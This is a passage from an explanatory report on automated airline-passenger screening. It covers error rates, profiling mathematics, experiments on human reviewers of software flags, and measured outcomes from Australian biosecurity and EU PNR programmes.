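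The stage at which errors are counted also matters, because a false hit that a PIU analyst discards does less harm than a search at the airport. The few official counts fall on both sides of the assumed rate. Austria's automated hits in early 2019, reported by EDRi, were well above one per thousand records, while Germany's fruitless searches in 2024, reported in Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*, were well below it. The estimate of 500,000 is best read as an illustration of how a seemingly tiny error rate adds up at this scale.

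### Moving the threshold

If the software gives each passenger a score, whoever sets the threshold can change the error rates in the first example, reducing one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The table shows how this might work for the same 100 million passengers and 100 offenders. It assumes that the scores of innocent travellers and offenders form two bell curves of equal width, with offenders scoring higher on average, and that the second row matches the first example.

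| Threshold | Offenders flagged | Offenders missed | Innocent travellers flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,200 |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| High | 74 | 26 | 10,000 | 1 in 136 |
| Very high | 54 | 46 | 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

Moving from the second row to the first catches eight more offenders but adds 900,000 false positives. Moving from the second row to the last removes 99,000 false positives, but the system then misses almost half the offenders. Only better information about passengers, which would move the two curves further apart, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

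The best row depends on how bad each error is, which mathematics cannot determine. Searching someone with a one-in-1,100 chance of being an offender is worthwhile if missing an offender is more than about 1,100 times as bad as searching an innocent person. Most people would probably accept a ten-minute search at those odds if the offender might be carrying a bomb. They might not if the search were for undeclared cigarettes and made passengers miss their flights. A low share of correct flags therefore does not prove that a system is useless, although critics sometimes treat it as proof.

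Courts and forensic laboratories face the same choice. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* explains that the best threshold for declaring a forensic match depends on what proportion of the people examined are guilty. It also cites the legal scholar E.K. Cheng, who argues that the law should keep the risk to innocent people acceptably low and not simply maximise total benefit. At airports, his view would support a limit on how many innocent travellers a system may flag, even if a lower threshold would catch a few more offenders.

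The preamble to the PNR Directive, which Wernick and colleagues quote, states that screening criteria should keep the number of wrongly identified innocent people to a minimum. A PIU could literally achieve this by flagging nobody, so someone has to decide how many missed offenders are tolerable. That decision is hard to check afterwards because an agency can count the searches that found nothing but not the offenders it missed. Wernick and colleagues point out that missed cases come to light only in a controlled test where the testers already know the right answers.

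### When a second check helps

Adding a human reviewer can greatly improve these figures. If an analyst examines all the flags in the first example, passes on 90 percent of the offenders and discards 99 percent of the innocent travellers, 81 offenders and 1,000 innocent people remain. About one verified match in 13 is then correct, but nine more offenders are missed.

This works only if the analyst's mistakes are largely independent of the software's. In Marina's case, the CBP analyst looked at the same shared telephone number that had triggered the rule. An analyst who sees only the facts that misled the software will tend to flag the same innocent people. If she agrees with it every time, 90 offenders and 100,000 innocent travellers remain flagged, just as before the review. She needs information the rule did not use, such as the trade fair that explained the group booking to the analyst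 in Lisbon.

When any one of several layers can trigger a search by itself, the system misses fewer offenders, but the false positives add up. The Senate committee's staff counted at least 22 mechanisms. If 22 worked independently and each flagged one innocent traveller in a thousand, together they would flag about 2.2 percent, or 2.2 million of the 100 million. If they all made the same mistakes, the total would stay at 100,000, but those people would be stopped under one mechanism after another. Real systems presumably fall between these two cases.

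### How often to check the likeliest suspects

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, showed that under certain conditions, checking people in proportion to the risk they pose works no better than ignoring the risk. Under proportional checking, someone ten times as likely to be an offender faces ten times as many checks.

In his model a population contains exactly one offender. Person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and each check falls on person i with probability qᵢ. If person i is the offender, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach that person, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a particular number on a die. Weighting each case by its probability gives

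expected number of checks = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

where Σ means the sum over everyone in the population. If officers check all N people equally often, every qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If they check in proportion to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, each term is 1, and the sum is again N. The lowest value comes from making qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so that someone nine times as likely to be the offender faces only three times as many checks.

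Take 100 people, one of whom (the suspect) is the offender with probability 0.5, while the other 99 share the remaining 0.5 equally.

| Officers check people | Checks if the suspect is guilty | Checks if someone else is guilty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 2 | 198 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 11 | 109 | 60 |

With proportional checking, officers find a guilty suspect almost at once, but if the suspect is innocent, they waste half their checks on the same person. The square-root method gives the suspect about 9 percent of the checks, which is still roughly ten times as many as anyone else.

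The result depends on several assumptions, which *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) sets out more carefully than Press did. The assumptions are that there is exactly one offender, the probabilities are correct and do not change, a check never flags an innocent person, and the search continues until the offender is found. In the basic version, a check also always recognises the offender. Most importantly, earlier checks do not affect who is selected, so officers may search someone today whom they cleared yesterday.

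That last assumption matters a great deal. If officers could line up the 100 people, start with the suspect and never check anyone twice, they would need only 26 checks on average. Airports cannot line up a whole population, but they can record whom they have already checked. The limit on encounters in TSA's Quiet Skies programme, for example, avoided some of the repeated searches that make proportional checking inefficient.

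Hoogstrate and Klaassen also consider people who pass the checkpoint more often than others. If two travellers are equally likely to be the offender and one flies ten times as often, the optimal chance of a check on each trip is ten times lower for the frequent flyer, who would otherwise take up too many of the checks. This is a reason to screen frequent flyers less even if they are no more trustworthy than others, whereas the usual reason is that they are better known. In research described by the University of Illinois, Jacobson and Lee simulated screening methods that allow for errors in passengers' estimated risk. Jacobson's earlier work had suggested that security staff could use their resources better by giving the lowest-risk travellers less scrutiny.

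Wrong estimates are a serious weakness of any profile. If the suspect in the table is no more likely to be guilty than anyone else, proportional checking needs about 196 checks on average, the square-root method 108 and equal checking still 100. Press told Pacific Standard, in *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn’t Work*, that uniform sampling needs no data and "never can be worse than you expect". He also did not think airports could realistically use the square-root method.

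### One chance or many

The strongest reply to Press comes from Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, who points out that a suicide bomber who gets through the checkpoint will not come back for another check. Security staff should therefore minimise the chance that an attacker gets through on that one occasion, rather than the average number of checks needed to find one eventually. If officers can check only one of the 100 people above, they have a 50 percent chance of finding the offender by picking the suspect, about 5 percent using the square-root method and 1 percent picking at random.

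Meng gives a larger example with 880 travellers and enough staff to search 220. Forty travellers each have a 1 percent chance of being the attacker, 200 have a chance of one in 400, and 640 have a chance of one in 6,400. If staff select travellers at random, the attacker has a 75 percent chance of escaping. The square-root method reduces this to about 34 percent, and searching the 220 people with the highest risk reduces it to 15 percent. Meng also found an error in a later article by Press, whose formula could produce probabilities greater than one.

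If the offender passes through many times, the best strategy approaches checking everyone equally. Press's model therefore suits a courier who crosses the border every month better than a bomber. Even with many passes, good information about risk has some value. In Meng's example, the offender's chance of escape under the best strategy is never more than a third of what it would be under uniform selection, however many opportunities officers have. But this requires precise knowledge of everyone's risk, and Meng calls it remarkable how well uniform selection does without any.

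Whether real estimates are good enough has to be tested with data, which is easier where offenders are more common. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that police who frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon could find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. Police find weapons often enough to test this prediction, but there have been too few aircraft bombers to test a profile of them in the same way.

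### Secrecy and random selection

All these calculations treat the probabilities as fixed, but real offenders may react to the checks. Meng mentions this among the complications his formulas leave out.

Suppose a thousand passengers belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and staff can search 100 of them. Past cases suggest that 80 percent of offenders belong to group A. If staff search only that group, they search a fifth of it and catch 16 percent of all offenders, compared with 10 percent if they select passengers at random. But if the offenders learn the rule and all move to group B, staff who search only group A will catch none of them, while random selection would still catch 10 percent.

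This is the security argument for secret criteria. A profile is better than random selection only as long as most offenders cannot adapt to it, and in this game it loses its advantage once more than 37.5 percent of them do. The argument is sound, but it is stronger for some criteria than for others, because people can easily change some details of a trip but cannot change their age. Lawmakers have accepted some disclosure on that basis or a similar one. The ETIAS regulation names the six characteristics that its screening rules may use, though not the combinations that will count as risky.

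Travellers can also learn about a secret rule from whether they are stopped. A fixed rule treats similar trips alike, so its results reveal something about it even if officials never explain them. Secrecy slows this learning but does not prevent it, and the speed depends on what travellers can see. According to Wernick and colleagues, passengers in the EU find out about the assessment only if an officer stops them, so a match that an analyst discards reveals nothing to them. Offenders who belong to an organisation may hear about many journeys, while a person acting alone knows only about his own.

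Random selection limits what anyone can learn, because a traveller may be stopped by chance and an uneventful trip does not prove that a traveller looks harmless. It also leaves every group with some chance of being searched. In the game, staff could use 70 searches on group A and spread the other 30 at random over everyone. They would catch about 14 percent of offenders while the rule stayed secret, slightly fewer than before, but would still catch 3 percent if the secret got out and every offender moved to group B. CAPPS selected some passengers at random, and so does Secure Flight.

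Officials can also announce random checks without weakening them. The Daily Texan's *UT professor says profiling not effective against terror* (2010) quotes Press as listing deterrence and robustness against false assumptions among the advantages of uniform selection. Random searches also provide evidence about the rules themselves, because they include people whom the rules ignored. Records of rule-based searches contain no results for those people, so the records cannot show what a model built on them misses.

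The low base rate also limits this benefit. In the first example, searching 1 percent of all passengers at random would find an average of one offender per million searches, far too few to measure anything. Random searches can show how much contraband a rule misses, but they can hardly show how many terrorists it misses.

### Honest people who try to look safe

Innocent travellers adapt too, as offenders do. Strategic classification, a field between computer science and economics, studies what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better result from an automated assessment. In the standard model, people know the criteria and weigh the drawbacks of a change against its benefits. If a traveller would pay 100 euros to avoid the lost time and embarrassment of a search, a change that reduces her chance of being searched from 50 to 10 percent is worth up to 40 euros to her, whether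 or not she has anything to hide.

When honest travellers change their plans to avoid being flagged, the number of false positives falls at first. But those who cannot change are still flagged, so a larger share of the false positives are people with less money or less freedom in how they travel. Someone who has to leave at short notice for a funeral, for example, cannot plan the trip weeks ahead. Offenders have more to lose from a search, so they will usually accept more expense or inconvenience to avoid one. If they can make the same change as easily as everyone else, the criterion gradually stops distinguishing them from honest people. The authority may respond with stricter criteria, and honest travellers then have to do more to be treated the same way.

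According to the theory, a criterion keeps its value if meeting it is much harder or riskier for an offender than for an honest person. A voluntary background check is a plausible example, because it requires a fee and some time from an honest applicant but may expose someone with a criminal history. An authority can publish such a requirement and even encourage people to meet it.

When the criteria are secret, travellers respond to what they imagine the rules to be. A person might avoid a destination, a book or a religious gathering that no rule mentions, and so give up something of value without reducing her chance of a search. The model predicts that people will do this if they fear a search enough and the change seems small, though surveys and interviews are needed to show whether they do. The model also suggests that secrecy may affect honest travellers and organised offenders unequally.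 Someone who flies twice a year has little experience to learn from, and may still be guessing long after an organisation that sends many people has worked out roughly what the rule is.

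## Experiments on people who review a machine's warning

When critics object that a computer picks out travellers for searches, officials usually reply that a human reviews its output. The PNR Directive requires such a review in the EU, and DHS describes one for CBP's rule matches. A review is reassuring only if the reviewer would notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement in airport screeners, police officers, recruiters and bank staff. Most tasks involved pictures or applications rather than flagged passengers, so applying the results to an analyst at a targeting centre takes some guesswork.

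A reviewer can wrongly forward a flag or wrongly discard one. Public debate concentrates on the first mistake, but the evidence is stronger for the second.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers without screening experience to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, see-through objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when 1 percent of the pictures contained a tool instead of 50 percent.

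After seeing hundreds of pictures without a target, people want stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. This is like raising the threshold of a risk score, except that nobody has decided to raise it and the person may not notice. People also miss targets because they look at fewer of the objects in each picture when targets are rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains.

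Some of the misses may occur because someone who has pressed "nothing there" hundreds of times presses it again by reflex. In one simple task, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but with realistic X-ray pictures of luggage it remained despite that option.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms in a test session, half of them showing cancer. The researchers also added the same 100 cases to the hospital's normal work over many months, where cancer was rare. There, the radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers, more than double their miss rate in the test session. Ordinary work differs from a test session in other ways, such as interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

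Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found a similar effect at the checkpoint. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the sets came in a fixed order. The participants were airport screeners, but they examined bags, whereas someone reviewing flags examines a person's records.

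Checking faces is closer to a border officer's work. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) had about 700 people each make 100 comparisons between a video of a turning head and the photograph in a US passport. About 135 of them said they worked as border patrol officers, airport security officers, police officers or guards. Others checked IDs in bars, and the rest had no such experience. Depending on the group, 10, 50 or 90 percent of the passports were fake, meaning they showed someone else.

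Participants accepted more fakes when fakes were rare, and wrongly rejected more genuine passports when those were rare. The professionals followed the same pattern. The share of fakes had a large effect on how readily people accepted a passport (a partial eta-squared of 0.29, where the researchers count anything above 0.25 as large). Occupation made almost no difference to how well people could tell the faces apart (0.009). The participants worked online, reported their own occupations and faced no consequences for mistakes. Even the lowest share of fakes was probably far higher than what an officer sees at an airport, so the experiment may understate the problem.

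For someone reviewing flags, rarity means that few of the flags she sees are correct. In the earlier example of 100 million passengers, only one flag in 1,100 was correct, so almost everyone she reviewed would be innocent and she could start discarding flags too easily. That example assumed that she mistakenly discarded nine of the 90 flagged offenders. If rarity multiplied her misses by four, she would discard 36 and pass on only 54. Nobody has shown that the laboratory ratio applies to passenger records, but rarity would probably increase misses there too.

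Reviewers are more likely to make the opposite error, accepting a false flag, when most flags are correct, as they might be when a passport number matches a stolen document. They would then resemble the participants who were shown passports that were 90 percent fake and turned away people with genuine ones. An analyst who handled both kinds of flag could make both errors in one shift.

Rarity also matters when people look for common and rare targets together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Game players differ greatly from trained officials, but the result suggests that an analyst who regularly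 confirms flags for drug couriers may stay alert to couriers and overlook a rarer kind of offender.

### Following the software's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is understandable, because checking software that has been right a thousand times seems a waste of effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an agency improves its software, its staff may therefore become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

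However, two linked experiments on public-sector decisions found no evidence of automation bias. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

The second experiment did find selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Dutch civil servants in a later replication did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them wary. Schools and airports are very different settings, but the reviewer's task is similar when a prediction conflicts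 with the rest of the file.

Police officers can also be selective about which recommendations they trust. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. This is more selective than what researchers call algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to rely on software. Such selectivity helps when the software is wrong and the officer's instinct is right, but it also leads prejudiced officers to reject correct advice.

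Selective adherence is arguably worse for travellers than blind obedience, because an officer who obeyed every flag would at least treat all flagged travellers alike. A selective reviewer might clear a businessman but uphold the flag on a young man from a stereotyped group who matches the same rule. If the rule itself is neutral, an audit of the software alone would find nothing wrong.

For the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to study human oversight of advice on hiring and lending. According to the European Commission, the participants chose whom to hire or lend to from a pool of applicants, with advice from a system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. The EU Policy Lab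 (2025), the Commission unit behind the research, reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

Participants' willingness to follow the system did not depend on whether it was fair, though they did not necessarily follow every recommendation. One likely reason is that a reviewer sees one case at a time. Rejecting a single qualified applicant can look reasonable, and discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. Similarly, a PIU analyst can see that one Brazilian engineer on a group booking looks harmless, but not that a rule flags Brazilians three times as often as other visitors. Reviewing individual flags is therefore a poor safeguard against a biased rule, however carefully the analyst works, and somebody has to compare how often the rule flags each group.

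The participants worked online with invented applicants, so their mistakes hurt nobody. Reviewers who can ruin a real person's trip might be more careful. However, the result does not depend on how capable AI was at the time, because the researchers decided what the system would recommend.

Newer work is more favourable to advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and some of them saw the model's two best answers. This help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

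The researchers interpret the difference as a sign of overreliance. This is questionable because people who saw wrong advice did no worse than people who saw none. If they had copied the model, their accuracy on those questions should have fallen. The difference may instead have arisen because correct advice helped people.

The same researchers tried splitting each question into smaller tasks and hiding the model's answers. This removed the difference between the two sets of questions, but accuracy on those the model had answered correctly was 25.1 points lower than with the two suggestions. Hiding the software's output from a reviewer protects her from its mistakes but also deprives her of its help. The questions were not about travellers, but a targeting centre faces the same trade-off when it decides what to show an analyst first.

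*AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that teams of humans and AI often do no better than the AI alone, even when they outperform unaided humans. Where that is true, the reviewer adds at least as many errors as she corrects. She may still be worth having, since she can answer for a decision or recognise an unusual situation, but an agency should not assume that she makes the software's flags more accurate.

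### Whether reasons help

If reviewers accept or reject flags for bad reasons, an obvious remedy is to tell them why the software produced each flag. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce overreliance. Designers can help users understand the system better, by providing explanations or stating how certain its output is, or they can make users consider the evidence for themselves.

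Explanations have had mixed results. In the Dutch police experiment, they had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer and more elaborate explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fluent paragraph about a passenger's "unusual travel pattern" could have the same effect on an analyst, especially late in a shift.

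Other explanations do help. *AI Knows Best?* cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. Participants were also more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other. When both were wrong in the same direction, they could be doubly misleading. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, explanations can also improve people's judgement if they show clearly where the model's reasoning differs from their own.

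An explanation therefore seems useful when the reviewer can test it. If the screen showed only that Marina's booking had "links to a known or suspected terrorist", the warning would be accurate and alarming, but the analyst would have nothing to check. If it instead showed the organiser's telephone number, the eleven other bookings that contained it and the name of the events company, the analyst could see an innocent explanation within a minute.

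Even an analyst who knows exactly why a traveller matched a rule cannot tell whether the match matters unless she also knows how often people who match the rule turn out to be offenders. Without that figure, she may take a clear explanation of how the rule works as evidence that it works well.

### Pressures on the reviewer

Much of this work is done under time pressure. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that airport screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless. Time pressure also increases mistakes when people compare faces. An analyst reviewing flags may have longer, but she must still finish before the flight departs. If she has to choose between glancing at every flag and examining only some carefully, the order in which the software presents them can determine which travellers get the careful examination.

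The effect of unequal blame is harder to study. If an analyst discards a flag and the passenger attacks an aircraft, investigators will ask who she was, whereas an innocent passenger whose flag she forwards loses an hour and does not know whom to blame. To protect herself, she would forward doubtful cases. The nearest experimental evidence is indirect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards made people quicker and more accurate at finding rare targets than equal rewards did. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Laboratory rewards are a weak substitute for the fear of a public inquiry, so the experiment cannot show whether blame or rarity would have the stronger effect at a targeting centre.

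Reviewers also learn little from their mistakes. Somebody could tell an analyst when she forwards a flag and the search finds nothing, but when she discards a flag, the passenger travels on and she almost never finds out whether he was carrying drugs. Her experience therefore consists mainly of decisions to discard flags, which seem correct because she hears nothing more about them, and years of this work could make her more confident without making her more accurate.

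A warning can also influence how the next official interprets what they see. In visual-search experiments, cues about the likelihood of a target changed how much evidence people wanted and how long they kept looking. The presence or absence of a flag is such a cue. The officer who questioned Marina in New York already knew that something had linked her to a suspect. If she hesitated over who had paid for her flight, he might have taken it for evasion, when an officer without the flag would have assumed she was tired. The experiments used pictures, so extending their results to interviews is an inference, but it is plausible because answers to an officer's questions are often more ambiguous than an X-ray.

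The warning can also affect Marina's later trips, because the next officer may see in ATS that a colleague once stopped her. He could easily take that stop as a second reason for suspicion, although the stop and the warning are both based on the same telephone number.

### When review is a real decision

More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to get new information. In several experiments, extra time to look at the same material has done little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how researchers tested seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and found that only one worked. Weatherford and colleagues likewise report that neither extra time nor warnings about errors had prevented the problem in earlier face-matching studies. An analyst with twenty minutes should check a hotel booking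 or telephone the airline rather than reread the flag.

She also needs information that the rule did not use, and preferably a chance to form a view before she sees the flag. The agency could show her the booking first, ask for a provisional judgement, and then reveal the flag and the reason for it. She would still benefit from the software's advice, unlike the participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, who lost that benefit when the researchers hid the answers. The agency could also record how often the flag changed her mind. Reviewing in two steps would take longer, so it suits decisions with serious consequences, such as a recommendation to refuse boarding, better than a brief bag search.

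People with formal authority to overrule the software must also be able to use it in practice. When a CBP lookout makes the referral mandatory, the officer in the secondary area makes the first real decision. An analyst's authority is also weak if she must write a page to discard a flag but can pass it on with one click, or if supervisors question her only about the flags she discards.

The one remedy that worked was short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback on each answer. Afterwards, people detected more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, so at an airport more innocent travellers might face a search. Feedback without the extra targets can make detection worse. In an earlier face-matching experiment by Weatherford's group, participants who were told how they had done missed even more of the rare fake IDs, possibly because they learned how rare fakes were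 from a long run of messages confirming genuine IDs.

Baggage screening already has a system for supplying targets and feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how many airports project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they noticed them. In a comparison of breast-screening procedures, however, inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image. International regulations also require initial and recurrent training for baggage screeners, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

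A PIU or targeting centre could run a similar test with invented passenger records. Some would contain a real reason for concern, while others would match a rule for a harmless reason that a careful analyst could discover. The agency would have to remove the records before they reached an airline or a border officer. It could then compare how often reviewers passed on each kind. If they passed on both equally often, their review would not be separating suspicious travellers from harmless ones. The agency could not learn this from the overall share of flags discarded, because a reviewer who discarded four out of five at random would look just as independent as one who chose carefully.

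## What has been measured at airports and borders

An agency knows the right answer for each invented record it uses to test its reviewers, but not for real passengers. To find out how often it misses someone, it has to search people it would normally let through, which takes staff and annoys travellers. Australia's agriculture department did this at Sydney airport for two months in 2015. Most other published figures cover only the people an agency stopped.

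### Searching every passenger on one flight

Australian officers look for biosecurity risk material, such as fruit that may carry fruit flies or uncooked meat that may carry foot-and-mouth disease. Passengers are supposed to declare it on an arrival card. Normally an officer reads the card, asks questions and selects some passengers for an X-ray, a detector dog or a search by hand.

*Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (Lane, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes a period when staff examined every passenger's luggage instead of selecting whom to search. They did this from 18 June to 20 August 2015 on one regular flight, chosen because officers often found material on it. They also recorded each passenger's age, sex, citizenship (grouped by region), occupation, reason for visiting and whether they had declared anything. Of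 3,361 passengers, 6.5 percent, or about 218, were carrying something undeclared.

The researchers then tested whether software could have picked out those 218. They fitted seven statistical models, including a small neural network and logistic regression, which gives each trait a weight and converts the total into a probability. They divided the records into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, so that each test used only passengers left out of the training. They repeated this with new divisions until they had 100 tests. In each test, the model ranked the passengers by estimated risk, and a simulated search selected those at the top.

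One measure of accuracy was log-loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a passenger is carrying fruit, a model that put the chance at 50 percent receives a penalty of 0.7, and one that put it at 1 percent receives 4.6. Two of the seven models did so badly on this measure that the researchers dropped them. The other five performed about equally well. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, came first, but its lead was not statistically significant.

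Lane and colleagues report their main result as efficiency, which is the share of searches that find something divided by the share that would if staff chose passengers at random. Officers who chose by their own judgement had an efficiency of 1.3, and models that used all the recorded traits did up to 50 percent better than the officers. The table applies these ratios to a search of one passenger in ten. Its last row is an upper limit because it assumes the models' largest advantage.

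| Who chooses the 336 passengers | Carriers found | Carriers missed | Searches that find something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 22 | 196 | 1 in 15 |
| Officers | 28 | 190 | 1 in 12 |
| The best model, at most | 43 | 175 | 1 in 8 |

The software clearly improves on both alternatives. But it misses about 80 percent of the carriers, and seven of its eight searches find nothing, even though the offence is common and the model was trained on passengers from the same flight.

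Age, occupation and reason for visiting were much more useful for prediction than citizenship, sex or whether the passenger had declared anything. Inspectors had long suspected that a passenger who declares one item may still have another in the bag, and the data support this. The weak result for citizenship contrasts with the 2012 survey, in which European border guards said they believed nationality helps them recognise irregular travellers. But the offences are different, and passengers on one flight may come largely from a few countries, in which case citizenship would do little to distinguish them.

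A model that used only age and sex, which an officer can judge by eye, still did better than the officers as long as staff searched no more than about 30 percent of passengers. However, the comparison with officers is the weakest part of the study, because officers and software never chose from the same group of passengers. The officers' figure of 1.3 came from a separate survey, in which the department inspects passengers after the normal screening to see how well officers chose. The rate of undeclared material was higher in that survey than in the census, and the researchers had to assume that the officers' advantage over random choice would have been the same in both.

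The result may not carry over to other flights, because the models were trained on one flight in one season and nobody tested them on a second. The models were also never used in screening, so the study could not show how passengers would adapt to them. The census itself was imperfect, since an X-ray can miss items such as apples.

Terrorism is too rare for this method. At the rate used in the earlier example, one offender per million passengers, officials would have to search about 218 million people to find as many offenders as the Sydney staff found among 3,361.

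### What ordinary records leave out

In normal operations, staff at Sydney record a passenger's details only when they find undeclared material. If officers had chosen 336 passengers from the census flight with their usual skill, the passengers would have fallen into four groups:

| | Carrying undeclared material | Carrying nothing undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 28 | 308 |
| Not searched | 190 | 2,835 |

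The ordinary records would contain only the 28. The department could use them to describe the people it catches, but it would also need the 308 to work out how often a search is justified. It could get that number by recording every search. The 190 are harder to count, because the department could find them only by searching passengers whom the officers did not choose.

This gap can also mislead a model. Suppose officers search students more often than pensioners. Most of the carriers in the records will then be students, even if pensioners carry just as much. A model trained on those records will rate students as risky, officers will search more of them, and next year's records will seem to confirm the rating. To prevent this, Lane and colleagues recommend that staff always search a random sample of the passengers whom a model rates as low risk. They left this sample out of their simulation,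 so their efficiency figures do not include the extra searches.

Official statistics about passenger data usually cover the first of the four groups and sometimes the second, so readers should check which groups are included.

### Flags and rejected flags in the EU

Under Article 20 of the PNR Directive, EU member states must report at least two numbers each year: how many passengers' data they collected and exchanged, and how many passengers they identified for further examination. They do not have to report what the examinations found or how many offenders passed through without being examined.

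The most widely cited figures come from a European Commission staff document (2020). In 2019, software flagged 0.59 percent of the passengers whose data the PIUs had collected. After human review, the units passed on 0.11 percent of all these passengers to the police, customs or another authority, so reviewers rejected roughly four flags in five. The rejection rate was about the same in 2018, when the software flagged only 0.25 percent and the units passed on 0.04 percent.

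Reviewers at the PIUs evidently overrule the software often. This partly eases the concern, raised by experiments on automation bias, that they would approve whatever the software showed them. But the figures do not show whether the reviewers discarded the right flags.

The Commission goes beyond its evidence when it writes that the review "ensures the elimination" of false positives. It defines a false positive as a match that further processing does not confirm. By that definition, a match that a reviewer forwards cannot be a false positive, even if she was wrong to forward it. A better test would look at what the police found when they met the 110 passengers, but the PIUs often do not know this. Staff in some member states told the Commission that the authorities gave them little feedback, partly because of confidentiality and because investigations take a long time to conclude.

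The percentages are also rough. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)305* (2020), the report that the staff document accompanies, acknowledges that member states do not compile their statistics in a standard way and that the numbers are not suited to "hard quantitative analysis". In 2019 some units were still connecting airlines to their systems, and some had barely begun to use targeting rules.

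Newer and more detailed figures exist for Germany, because opposition members of parliament regularly ask for them. The federal government (Bundesregierung) published its answers in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), which covers 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). For Belgium, The Brussels Times' *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026) summarises the annual report of the centre that oversees the country's PIU.

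| | Flagged, per 100,000 passengers | Passed on after review, per 100,000 | Share of flags rejected | Known arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 250 | 40 | 84% | Not reported |
| EU, 2019 | 590 | 110 | 81% | Not reported |
| Germany, 2024 | 139 | 59 | 58% | 1,525 |
| Germany, 2025 | 140 | 57 | 59% | 1,556 |
| Belgium, 2025 | Not reported | 10 | Not reported | 80 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Germany counts frequent flyers more than once, and it combines repeated hits on the same passenger and flight into one case. Belgium's total includes international bus journeys from mid-2025. German analysts rejected a smaller share of flags, but given these differences, that does not show they were less careful than analysts elsewhere. Their software may have produced fewer bad matches.

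Most of the flags that the German reviewers see come from comparison with databases. In 2025 the system processed data on about 177 million passengers. Database comparison produced 242,427 cases, while targeting rules, which the German authorities call patterns, produced 4,615, or about 13 a day and less than 2 percent of all cases. In October 2025 the German PIU was running 83 patterns, of which 53 were for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. The oldest had been in use since December 2021.

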